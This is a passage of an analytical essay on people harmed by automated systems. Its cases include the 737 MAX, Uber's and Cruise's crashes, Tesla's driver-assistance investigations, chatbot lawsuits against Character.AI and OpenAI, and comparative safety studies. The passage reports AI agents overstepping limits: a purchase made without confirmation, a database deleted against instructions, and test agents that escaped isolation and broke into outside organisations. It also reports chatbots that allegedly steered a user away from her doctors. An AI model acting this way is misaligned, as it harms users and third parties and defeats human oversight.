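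Boeing had assumed that a pilot would respond to an MCAS error in about four seconds. In a simulator test in 2012, one of its own test pilots took more than ten. Aviation Week's *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds* says that Boeing changed neither the aircraft's design nor its pilot training. A U.S. House committee accused the company of concealing information from the FAA and its customers. Boeing acknowledged that its assumption had been wrong, but AirlineGeeks' *U.S. House Condemns Boeing, FAA in 737 MAX Disasters* notes that FAA rules had not required it to disclose the test. If the accusation and this account of the rules are both correct, the rules allowed Boeing to withhold a result that undermined its safety case.

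Boeing had a commercial reason to keep pilot training short. It wanted pilots who already flew the 737 to qualify for the MAX with "Level B" training, which they could do on a computer, without a simulator. This made the aircraft cheaper for airlines and helped Boeing compete with the Airbus A320neo. Boeing had also promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the MAX needed simulator training. The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* describes how Boeing resisted anything that might put Level B at risk, including drawing attention to a new system that could push the nose down.

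The Democratic majority's staff wrote the report, so its harsher language may be partly political, but the discount and the test result are documented. They make the MAX one of the stronger cases for the argument that organisations save money by weakening supervision. The pilots still had the power to intervene, but Boeing had not given them the information and practice they needed to use it.

### Assistance and driverless operation

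Cars with driver assistance put ordinary motorists in a similar position to those pilots. A Level 2 system steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver has to watch the road constantly and remains responsible. Levels 4 and 5 cover driverless operation, according to Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation*. Both kinds of system meet the test of agency over people. A driver using assistance should be able to correct a mistake, but passengers in a driverless car may have no controls, and pedestrians have none in either case.

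A driverless system on test falls between the two, because the company puts an employee in the driver's seat to catch its mistakes.

### Uber's test car in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a modified Volvo, was driving itself at about 45 mph with an operator behind the wheel. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but can't fine anyone, reconstructed the last few seconds in its *Vehicle Automation Report*:

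| Seconds before impact | What the system did |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detected Herzberg and classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 | Changed the classification to "other" and predicted no movement |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Switched between "vehicle" and "other" several times |
| 2.6 | Classified her as a bicycle |
| 1.5 | Went back to "other" and planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Classified her as a bicycle again, now directly in the car's path, and began a one-second delay |
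| 0.2 | Started to slow gently and sounded an alert |

The classifications mattered because the system predicted an object's path partly from its earlier positions, and it stopped using those positions each time the label changed. Herzberg had been walking steadily across the road, but each new label removed that history from the prediction. The system also could not anticipate her crossing there because, as the NTSB found, "the system design did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians" (quoted in Fortune, 2019).

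Uber had added the one-second delay to stop the car braking hard for false alarms. During that second, the system held back emergency braking while it checked the danger and the operator had a chance to take over. If hard braking could no longer prevent the crash after the delay, the system would only slow the car gently and sound an alert, even if braking hard would make the impact less severe.

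A simplified calculation shows how much harm this rule could do. A car travelling at 20 metres a second, about 45 mph, covers 24 metres in 1.2 seconds. Braking at 7 metres per second squared, it needs 20² ÷ (2 × 7), or about 29 metres, to stop, so it would hit someone 24 metres ahead even if it braked immediately. It would hit them at about 18 mph, compared with about 41 mph if it waited one second before braking. Real brakes take a moment to reach full force, so the actual difference would have been smaller, but slowing down can save a life even when it doesn't prevent a collision.

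Uber switched off the Volvo's own automatic emergency braking whenever Uber's computer was driving, because the two systems were incompatible. The operator was the remaining safeguard. She was looking down towards her phone, according to an NTSB account quoted by Bus & Motorcoach News, and took the wheel a fraction of a second before the impact.

Watching a machine that nearly always works is hard, and Uber had made it harder by giving one person the whole job. Streetsblog USA, citing Bloomberg, reports that each car had carried two operators until about five months before the crash. The second operator had mainly recorded data and might not have seen Herzberg in time, but might well have noticed the phone. Streetsblog also reports that the NTSB found that the Arizona programme lacked a formal safety plan and dedicated safety staff.

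The NTSB concluded in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road. Contributing factors included Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of its operators and failure to deal with their complacency, all of which the NTSB attributed to an inadequate safety culture. It also cited Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's lack of oversight. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, and the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

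The order of those causes is open to criticism. The operator made the last mistake, but Uber had designed a system that depended on her watching the road and then did little to check that she was. When the company resumed testing on public roads, it put two operators in each car. It also told the NTSB that its revised software would have begun braking for Herzberg more than four seconds before the impact. If Uber's own analysis is right, a technical fix was feasible.

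### Cruise's robotaxi in San Francisco

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran driverless robotaxis. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman, threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, and fled. The robotaxi also hit her, then stopped. A human driver might have done no better than the robotaxi up to that point.

The software then wrongly classified the crash as a side impact. Pulling over usually makes sense after a minor side impact, but the robotaxi did so with the woman trapped underneath. It dragged her about 20 feet and severely injured her, according to Fortune (2024). Few human drivers would make this mistake, because a driver who knew that somebody had just gone under the car would not move it. One crash can't settle whether driverless cars injure people less often than human drivers do.

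Cruise reported the crash to regulators, but at first it told some of them that the car had stopped after hitting the woman and left out that it had then dragged her. On 3 October it met several agencies and tried to show them a 45-second video that included the car pulling over. Connection problems stopped some officials from seeing that part, and nobody from Cruise described it aloud, according to ITS International's *Cruise says it 'fell woefully short' in aftermath of October 2023 collision*.

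Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate its conduct. The firm interviewed 88 employees and contractors and reviewed more than 200,000 documents. It criticised poor leadership and an "us-versus-them" attitude towards regulators (Rogerson, 2024, *Accident report slams Cruise leadership*), but found that the evidence did not establish an intention to mislead them.

That finding deserves some caution because, as the law professor Bryant Walker Smith (2024) notes, the firm's clients included both Cruise and General Motors, and its report contains nothing about General Motors' internal discussions. He also notes that Cruise mentioned the dragging in a later written report to the federal regulator, which counts against a lasting plan to hide it. In November 2024, Cruise admitted in an agreement with federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report to influence an investigation,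 and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine.

Cruise faced consequences much larger than the small fine. California suspended its driverless permit within weeks, citing safety and misrepresentation. Many of its leaders lost their jobs, the company cut 24 per cent of its workforce, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. The case is a counterexample to the claim that deployers escape the consequences of harm, although it is hard to say how severe those consequences would have been if Cruise had described the dragging at once.

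### Tesla and driver attention

Tesla's Autopilot keeps a car in its lane and at a safe distance from the vehicle in front. It is a Level 2 system, so the driver must supervise it constantly. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator that can seek recalls of unsafe cars, examined 956 crashes in which someone initially alleged that Autopilot was on.

NHTSA could learn little about Autopilot from about half of the Tesla crashes it reviewed, because the data were insufficient, another driver was at fault, Autopilot wasn't on, or the crash was unrelated to the investigation. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) sorts the other 467 into 211 crashes in which the front of the Tesla hit something in its path, 145 in which the Tesla left a slippery road, and 111 in which it left the road after the driver had apparently turned off the automatic steering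 by accident. The frontal crashes killed 14 people.

For 109 of the frontal crashes, investigators could work out how long an attentive driver would have been able to see the hazard:

| Time the hazard was visible | Crashes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 | 17% |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 | 37% |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 | 39% |
| Less than 2 seconds | 8 | 7% |

These figures come from NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024). Most of these drivers had far more time than the Therac-25's operators, and more than half had at least as long as Uber's operator did. But in 82 per cent of the 135 crashes with suitable data, the driver did not brake or braked less than a second before impact. These drivers had passed Autopilot's attention checks, which before the recall relied mainly on detecting a slight force on the steering wheel. A driver can apply that force without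 looking at the road.

NHTSA called Tesla an "industry outlier" for combining a weak check on driver attention with few limits on the use of Autopilot. If a driver tried to adjust the steering, Autopilot resisted and then switched its steering off, while competing systems let the driver steer and then resumed. The agency also criticised the name "Autopilot" for suggesting that the driver is not in control.

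NHTSA did not calculate how often Autopilot crashes. Tesla automatically receives data mainly on crashes that set off airbags or similar devices, and only 18 per cent of police-reported crashes in the US set off an airbag. NHTSA's sample also excludes every case in which a driver intervened successfully, so, like the incident databases, it cannot be used to calculate a rate of harm.

In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars and sent them a software update with stronger warnings. It had installed the update on nearly 99 per cent of them by January 2026, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). NHTSA identified 20 crashes after the update and, in April 2024, opened an inquiry into whether the recall was adequate. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) notes that owners had to opt in to part of the fix and could easily reverse it. The inquiry's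 outcome is unclear.

#### Full Self-Driving

Tesla also sells a more capable Level 2 system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which can follow a route through city streets. Tesla counted about 1.7 million paying customers for it by December 2026. Despite the system's name, the driver remains responsible. Tesla says it has repeatedly told drivers this, but Ott's *Tesla granted more time in US investigation into its self-driving tech* reports that many drivers in accidents have said the car gave no warning before it behaved erratically. In 2025 a Florida jury found Tesla partly responsible for a death in an Autopilot crash.

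One NHTSA investigation concerns glare, dust and other conditions that impair the system's cameras. The car is supposed to detect the problem and alert the driver. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) covers nine incidents, one of them fatal. It finds that in the crashes it reviewed, the system alerted the driver only immediately before the crash or not at all, which would have left an inattentive driver almost no chance of avoiding it. Tesla began updating the detection software in June 2024, seven months after the fatal crash, and its own analysis suggested that the update might have affected three of the nine incidents. In March 2026 NHTSA moved to an engineering analysis, the step it must take before seeking a recall. The analysis covers 3.2 million cars (Chakraborty, 2026).

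A second investigation, from October 2025, concerns cars that ran red lights or drove on the wrong side of the road. NHTSA began with 58 reports, including 14 crashes that injured 23 people, and had 62 complaints by December. The investigation is at an early stage, and such cases don't always end in a recall. In April 2026, for example, the agency closed an investigation of a feature for moving parked Teslas by phone, after about 100 minor crashes and no injuries, according to Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026).

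New fatal crashes continue to appear in federal filings. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, describe three in which a Tesla system was reportedly on, but that alone isn't enough to blame the system. In June 2026 a Tesla hit a house in Texas and killed a 76-year-old woman, and the driver told deputies he had been using driver assistance. The NTSB later found that he had pressed the accelerator all the way down, which overrode Autopilot, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*.

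Tesla is relaxing some of its attention checks. Its notes for version 15 of Full Self-Driving, reproduced in Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026), list "decreasing strictness in higher speed driver profiles" alongside better monitoring of drivers who wear hats or sunglasses. The company claims the new software needs far fewer critical interventions. If so, drivers may be safer overall, but they will also have less practice at intervening and less reason to expect to need to. Crash data for each driver profile would help show which effect is larger.

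#### Tesla's driverless cars

In September 2026 Tesla began carrying passengers in Austin in the Cybercab, a robotaxi with no steering wheel or pedals, and so no driver to blame if something goes wrong. The same day, NHTSA opened an audit of how Tesla had certified that the car met federal safety standards, many of which assume that a car has manual controls.

In October the agency also began considering a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis speed in active school zones. The petition and the agency's records describe four incidents, none of which involved a crash. Infobae's *Estados Unidos investiga si los robotaxis de Tesla superan el límite* (2026) contrasts the robotaxis with Tesla's assistance software, which has a "Mad Max" setting that exceeds speed limits. A driver chooses that setting and remains responsible for the car, whereas Tesla's system alone sets a robotaxi's speed past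 a school. NHTSA has until about 21 January 2027 to grant or reject the petition.

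## Chatbots and AI agents

On a literal reading of the test for agency over people, a chatbot has only influence, because it only produces words and its user can ignore them or close the window. A robotaxi with no steering wheel, by contrast, controls where its passenger goes.

The same literal reading gave a silly result for the official who signs every recommendation after forty seconds. With a chatbot, the user is the reviewer. Whether that review is real depends on the user having other sources of information, the presence of mind to use them, and somewhere else to go for help. A 14-year-old who believes he is in love with the chatbot may have none of these, while an adult who wants a recipe has them all.

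Whether a chatbot has agency over a user seems to depend on whether it has replaced a person who used to provide a service, whether the user depends on it, and whether it can take actions itself. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the *International AI Safety Report* that in experiments AI-generated content can be as persuasive as content that people write. But persuasiveness can't be the test, because a leaflet can also be persuasive without having agency over its reader. A rule that counted only actions would be the easiest to apply, but it would leave out nearly every death that families have blamed on a chatbot.

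### Tessa and the eating disorders helpline

In March 2023 the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), an American charity, decided to close a helpline it had run since 1999. According to the Daily Dot, which cites NPR, six paid workers and more than 200 volunteers ran the helpline and had struggled to keep up since the start of the pandemic. The workers formed a union, and two weeks later they learned they would lose their jobs. Gizmodo notes that former staff told reporters the dismissals were illegal retaliation.

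Press reports such as CBS News' *Eating disorder helpline shuts down AI chatbot that gave bad advice* presented a chatbot called Tessa as a replacement for the helpline's workers. Liz Thompson, chief executive of the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), had encouraged that reading. Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023) reports that she told volunteers NEDA would "begin to pivot to the expanded use of AI-assisted technology". In June she said closing the helpline and offering Tessa were separate decisions.

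Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, a psychologist who helped lead the team that built Tessa, says it could originally give only prewritten replies because the team thought AI wasn't ready for people with eating disorders. The team tested that version. In 2022 Cass, the company that ran Tessa for the charity free of charge, added a feature that used a generative model to write new answers.

In May 2023 Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had struggled with an eating disorder for years, asked Tessa, the National Eating Disorders Association's chatbot, how it supported people like her. Tessa soon gave her a weekly weight-loss target and a calorie limit. Many dieters get the same advice, but it can worsen an eating disorder. The association took Tessa down less than a day after Maxwell sent it screenshots of the conversation.

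The charity and the company blamed each other. Michiel Rauws, the head of Cass, says NEDA's contract covered the new feature. Thompson says nobody told the charity about it and she would have refused it. In a statement to Cheddar News, NEDA said its arrangement with Cass left "zero opportunity for generative programming". The contract would presumably show which account is right. Either the charity agreed to a feature it didn't understand, or it failed to notice that its supplier had changed the program.

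NEDA also had an earlier warning in October 2022, when Monika Ostroff, the head of another eating disorders charity, complained that Tessa had advised her to replace "unhealthy" snacks with healthy ones. Rauws says this advice was prewritten, but Fitzsimmons-Craft denies that her team wrote it. If Rauws is right, removing the generative model would not have removed all the bad advice. He also describes a second complaint, in early 2023, about an answer the model generated.

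The published accounts don't identify anyone whose illness got worse because of Tessa. Maxwell and many of the people who tried it after her were testing it. Tessa was offline before 1 June, when the helpline was due to close completely and leave it as the only service.

Tessa's advice could influence people but could not make them diet. Replacing the helpline would have given Tessa something closer to agency, because the definition of agency covers withholding help as well as doing harm. When Gizmodo's reporters typed "I hate my body", Tessa failed to respond. A helpline volunteer could have asked a question or suggested a doctor. With the helpline gone, a person who sent that message would have received no help from the charity, possibly without anyone there knowing.

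### Air Canada's chatbot

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022. Air Canada offered reduced fares to bereaved relatives, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on its website how to get one. The chatbot wrongly replied that passengers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Its reply linked to a page with the correct policy, which was that the airline did not accept applications after the journey.

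Moffatt bought full-price tickets from Vancouver to Toronto and back, applied for the reduction within days, and spent months trying to get it. In February 2023 an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline still didn't pay the refund.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claims case before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". The case is famous for that argument, though the airline may not quite have made it. Rivers held that the chatbot was part of the website and that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make it accurate. He also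 saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the site against another.

Moffatt had paid C$1,630.36 for flights that should have cost C$979.48. The tribunal awarded the C$650.88 difference plus interest and fees, for a total of C$812.02. Few people would call this a serious loss. The case also isn't evidence about generative models, because Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how its chatbot worked.

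The Air Canada case shows how influence and authority can combine to cause harm. The chatbot influenced Moffatt's decision to buy the tickets, but only Air Canada's staff could grant the refund, and they applied the real policy. If they had honoured the chatbot's answer, Moffatt would have lost nothing.

A chatbot's wrong answer can harm someone other than the person who asked. In 2024 the news site The Markup found that New York City's chatbot for business owners wrongly told landlords they could turn away tenants with housing vouchers, and employers that they could take a share of workers' tips. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites the chatbot's illegal advice as a failure in deployment. It is unclear whether anyone acted on these answers, but a tenant refused a flat because of one would never see the conversation and would have no chance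 to dispute it.

### The suits against Character.AI

Character.AI is an app where people talk to chatbots that play celebrities or fictional characters. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, felt he had fallen in love with one of the chatbots, according to a lawsuit by his mother, Megan Garcia. He died by suicide in February 2024.

Garcia sued that October. She alleged that the relationship led Sewell to withdraw from his family and that the company did not respond adequately when he wrote about harming himself (Duffy, 2026, *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*). In May 2025 a federal judge let most of the case proceed, without deciding whether the allegations were true.

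In January 2026 Character.AI, its two founders and Google agreed to settle Garcia's suit and four others from New York, Colorado and Texas. (Google had rehired the founders as part of a $2.7 billion licensing deal with Character.AI.) Gulf News' *Google, Character.AI agree to settle suits involving teen suicide* quotes a filing that describes a "mediated settlement in principle". The agreement still needed a court's approval, and the parties did not disclose its terms. If it holds, no court will decide the claims, and the settlement, like the one in the class action over Colossus, proves neither side's case.

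Character.AI had by then announced that it would stop users under 18 from having back-and-forth conversations with its chatbots. The company filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, with more than $50 million in debt. It blames high development costs, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. The lawsuits may also have contributed, since the company has mentioned "legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds", as quoted in Los Angeles Times' *Disney strikes $20-million deal for Character.ai's assets* (2026). On 4 November, a court approved the rules for a sale, according to the company's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). The company plans to close the platform if nobody makes a workable offer to keep it running.

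### The suits against OpenAI

Character.AI sold companionship from the start. ChatGPT is a general-purpose chatbot, and lawyers for several of the families suing its developer, OpenAI, say their clients first used it for things like schoolwork, recipes and research. Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* surveys these cases.

Matt and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 over the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam, alleging that ChatGPT isolated him from his relatives and encouraged his self-destructive thoughts. The same day, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards had sometimes failed to block content they should have blocked, usually because the software that screens conversations had underestimated how serious the content was (Kazinform, *California parents file lawsuit against OpenAI following son’s death*). OpenAI was describing the product in general and did not concede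 that this failure caused Adam's death.

In court, OpenAI denies responsibility. It argues that, if anything can be called the cause, Adam's "misuse" and "unforeseeable use" of ChatGPT contributed to his death. The claim that his use was unforeseeable is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement that it designs ChatGPT to recognise users in distress and direct them to professional help. To design for such users, the company must have foreseen that they would confide in ChatGPT.

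Other cases involve adults. Austin Gordon, a 40-year-old from Colorado, died by suicide in late 2025. His mother alleges that ChatGPT went from being a useful resource to a confidant and then an unlicensed therapist, and that OpenAI designed it in a way that fosters dependence (CBS News' *ChatGPT served as "suicide coach" in man's death, lawsuit alleges*). OpenAI called the death "very tragic" and said it had continued to improve how ChatGPT responds to distress.

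In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. Both estates are suing OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT fed his delusions, including his belief that she was spying on him. OpenAI argued that the federal suit over his death should not go ahead alongside the state suit over hers. Judge Richard Seeborg rejected that argument in April 2026 because a chatbot could have caused one death without causing the other, according to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. His ruling concerns only procedure, but the distinction between the deaths also matters for agency, because Adams had no choice about the chatbot's replies, whatever choice her son had.

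The parents of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, allege that he asked ChatGPT directly about ending his life 23 days before he died in April 2026. Their main complaint is that it alerted neither them nor the authorities (LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026)). They also say that for nearly three years he had used it only occasionally, for homework and hobbies. If so, this kind of harm can occur without long dependence.

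The suits vary in strength. One plaintiff alleges that ChatGPT helped his wife plan to kill him, but prosecutors dropped the criminal case against her for lack of evidence. Survivors of a 2025 shooting at Florida State University and victims' families are also suing OpenAI, which asked a federal court in November 2026 to dismiss their amended claims (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*).

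Plaintiffs filed 13 complaints against OpenAI over two days in October 2026, eight of them from state attorneys general (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). The states chiefly accuse the company of calling its products safe when they were harmful. They may be able to prove this without showing that a chatbot caused any particular death. Florida had brought a similar suit in June. As of late November, no court appears to have ruled on whether ChatGPT caused any of the deaths.

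#### Bowen Wan

The case of Bowen Wan, which did not involve suicide, may be the strongest example of dependence on a chatbot's advice. Wan, a 31-year-old software engineer in Seattle, had severe epilepsy. After learning she would lose her job, she worried that her medicine was affecting her speech in interviews, and in January 2026 she asked ChatGPT about reducing the dose. Her parents allege that it produced a day-by-day schedule for stopping the drug in about 25 days, and that it sometimes encouraged her not to tell her doctors.

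Wan expressed concern about the plan at least 158 times, according to a New York Times review of her chats described in City News Service's *Parents Sue OpenAI After Daughter Dies During ChatGPT-Advised Drug Taper*. She was checking the advice with the same system that had given it, and in some exchanges ChatGPT reassured her when she should have had urgent medical attention. Her neurologist said he would not have considered reducing the drug, so a single conversation with him would probably have stopped the plan.

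She died in February, about two days after her last dose. The medical examiner attributed her death to sudden unexpected death in epilepsy, and a test found that the level of the drug in her body was far below the usual therapeutic level. People can also die this way while taking their medicine. No court has ruled on the claims. OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and said the model involved, GPT-4o, was no longer available. The company removed it from the consumer version of ChatGPT on 13 February, around the time of her death.

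If the allegations are true, ChatGPT was in practice managing Wan's treatment. It still fails the literal test because she could have ignored it at any moment. But her own review was no longer a safeguard, and the plan kept her doctor out, which looks close to a system in which human approval is only a formality.

Dependence is a difficult test for agency because the result varies from one user to the next. The same chatbot, on the same day, would have agency over Wan but not over someone who asked it the same question and then rang a doctor. A deployer can't list in advance the people over whom its product has agency, but it can look for signs of dependence in conversations, as OpenAI has done.

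### What OpenAI's estimate can show

ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users in October 2025, when OpenAI estimated that 0.15 per cent of them (roughly 1.2 million people) had conversations in a given week with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. It estimated that 0.07 per cent (roughly 560,000) showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15 per cent (roughly 1.2 million) showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT.

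These figures measure distress from any cause. In American government surveys, about 5 per cent of adults report seriously considering suicide in the past year. A service with hundreds of millions of users would have many such users even if it neither harmed nor helped them.

The same is true of deaths. About 9 in every 100,000 people worldwide die by suicide each year. If ChatGPT's users had the same risk as everyone else and the chatbot had no effect on them, the expected number of deaths among 800 million users would be

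800,000,000 × 9 ÷ 100,000 = 72,000 a year,

or nearly 1,400 a week. Some of those people would have talked to ChatGPT shortly before they died. A death that follows a conversation is therefore not enough to show that the conversation contributed to it. The number that matters is

effect of the chatbot = deaths among users − deaths among the same people without it.

Nobody can observe the last term, and it could be larger than the one before it, in which case ChatGPT would be saving lives overall. Comparing users with non-users won't give a reliable estimate, because lonely or distressed people may be more likely to use a chatbot heavily. The withdrawal of GPT-4o might offer a better comparison. OpenAI could check whether signs of crisis became less common among the model's heaviest users after they lost access, though losing a chatbot they were attached to could have distressed some of them.

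The estimate is also uncertain. OpenAI did the measuring itself, and signs of crisis are so rare that even a very accurate detector can produce many false alarms. A detector that wrongly flagged 0.05 per cent of weekly users would add about 400,000 people to the total.

Chat logs are better evidence in an individual case. They record exactly what the chatbot produced and when, and no one had records that complete for the radiation accidents or the early insurance software. A jury can see whether the chatbot encouraged someone to die or discouraged them from seeking help, but the logs can't show what the person would have done without it.

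### Agents that take actions

An AI agent fits the definition more easily because it can buy, delete or send something before anyone objects. Rabanser and colleagues mention two examples. A Washington Post journalist asked OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, to find cheap eggs, and it bought a dozen for about $31 without the journalist's confirmation. An assistant made by Replit, a programming company, deleted a business's live database despite instructions not to.

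Neither mistake injured anyone, but the same failure would be serious in a system that paid benefits or ordered medicine. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models on two sets of tasks to measure how reliable such agents are. Over two years of releases, accuracy had improved considerably but reliability only a little.

One of their measures is consistency. They run the same task many times, and if the agent succeeds in a share *p* of the attempts, its score is

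(2*p* − 1)².

An agent that succeeds nine times out of ten scores 0.64 for consistency, and one that succeeds half the time scores zero. An agent that always fails scores a perfect 1 because its results never vary, and people can learn not to give it that task. If an agent approves a claim on Monday and refuses an identical one on Tuesday, staff who spot-check only Monday's decision will miss the problem.

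They also score safety, as

1 − (chance of breaking a rule × average severity when it does).

Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an average would hide rare disasters. An agent that breaks a rule in 1 per cent of tasks, always with the worst possible result, would score 0.99 for safety but cause 100 of the worst failures over 10,000 tasks. The researchers rely on a language model to judge whether an agent has broken a rule, so that model's mistakes affect the safety scores.

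#### Break-ins during tests

The most serious agent incidents of 2026 happened while developers were testing their own systems. In July, agents in an OpenAI test of hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

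Later in July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during tests it had misconfigured. Anadolu Agency reported that the incidents went back to April and that one of the models had released harmful software that ran on 15 systems.

The known victims of these intrusions were organisations. An organisation can lose money and staff time to an intrusion, but there is no public evidence that anyone lost care, liberty or a livelihood because of these, so they belong with the near misses. The agents still had agency in the fullest sense, because Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in OpenAI's test and could respond only once the attack was under way. A ChatGPT user, by contrast, chooses to start a conversation. A similar break-in at a hospital or a benefits agency could quickly harm people who had never heard of the company running the test.

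OpenAI paused some of its training after the Hugging Face attack. The eight states that sued the company in October cite the incident, and Iowa has added a separate claim over the testing of autonomous agents, according to Bernard and Hendrix.

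## Whether the automation itself was to blame

Someone can easily accept the argument's opening premise, that systems with agency over people have injured people, and still doubt that the automation was to blame. Clerks also refuse valid claims and drivers also hit pedestrians, so perhaps the machines did no worse than people would have. Or perhaps a harsh policy did the damage and would have done it with paper forms too.

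Incident databases can't settle the comparison with people, because they give no rate of harm. A few careful studies come closer.

### Compared with judges, drivers and radiologists

After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant goes home or waits for trial in jail. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) tested whether a program could predict better than judges which defendants would cause trouble if released. The researchers used 758,027 New York City cases from arrests between 2008 and 2013. New York law told judges to consider only the risk that a defendant would miss court, so the researchers trained the program to predict that risk from the charge and the defendant's record and age.

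The judges had released nearly half of the defendants whom the program ranked in the riskiest 1 per cent, and more than half of those released then missed court. In a simulation, jailing people in order of predicted risk reduced failures to appear by up to 24.7 per cent with the same number in jail, or reduced the number in jail by up to 41.9 per cent with no more failures to appear.

Nobody knows what the jailed defendants would have done if judges had released them. Suppose two young men face the same charge with the same record, and the judge releases the one whose family has come to court to vouch for him. The program's data include his appearance at trial but not his family's support, so it treats the other man as equally safe. Filling in the missing outcomes this way could make the program look better than it is.

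Kleinberg and colleagues partly solved this problem. Cases are assigned to judges more or less at random, and some judges release far more people than others. They started with the defendants whom lenient judges had released, whose later behaviour was on record, and had the program pick which of them to jail until the total jailed matched a stricter judge's. The program did better than the stricter judges. But this method can't test the release of anyone whom even the lenient judges jailed, so the predicted cut in jailing is less certain than the cut in missed court dates.

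This program had no authority over anybody, because it ran only on old records. In courts that use such scores, the judge can usually overrule them. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found that 90 per cent of the judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most judges' overrides were no better than random. These findings are evidence against the assumption that a human veto always reduces harm.

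Waymo's robotaxis have much more authority, since nobody sits in the driver's seat. The latest peer-reviewed study, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), covers 56.7 million driverless miles up to January 2025. Waymo's researchers compared the cars' crashes with police-reported crashes in the same cities and on similar roads. The cars had significantly fewer crashes than human drivers that injured someone, set off an airbag or caused a suspected serious injury. Injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections were 96 per cent less frequent, and none of the 11 types of crash was significantly more frequent.

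*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), which no journal had yet accepted, provides an outside check on the company's study of its own product. The researchers did the work for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that insurers fund. Robotaxi companies had to report even trivial scrapes, while human drivers leave many real crashes unreported. The researchers therefore read the accounts of 736 crashes and judged that a reasonable person would have told the police about only 22 per cent of them.

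Waymo's driverless cars accounted for 64 of these in about 50 million miles, 68 per cent fewer than the 200 or so expected at human drivers' rate. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) breaks the result down by city: the rate was 76 per cent lower in Phoenix, 71 per cent lower in Los Angeles, 35 per cent lower in San Francisco and 4 per cent higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

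Waymo reports a better result for San Francisco, with 90 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers up to June 2026. Its figure counts only crashes with injuries, covers a later period and adjusts for driving in the more dangerous parts of the city, so the two results could both be right. Across all its cities, Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, against 3.77 for human drivers. The human figure includes a correction for the 32 per cent of injury crashes that drivers are thought not to report. Without that correction, Waymo's rate would still be about 74 per cent lower, rather than 82 per cent.

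The evidence on deaths is much weaker. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in their data, but Americans have only a little more than one road death per 100 million miles, so an average driver would probably have had none in 50 million miles either. Most other robotaxi companies don't publish enough mileage data for anyone to repeat the calculation. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types instead, which lets it cover every company that files crash reports but doesn't give a crash rate.

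A randomised trial of AI in breast screening provides better evidence than either of these comparisons. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues report on 105,934 Swedish women in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. In the control group, two radiologists read each scan. In the other group, an AI system sent low-risk scans to one radiologist and high-risk scans to two, and highlighted suspicious areas.

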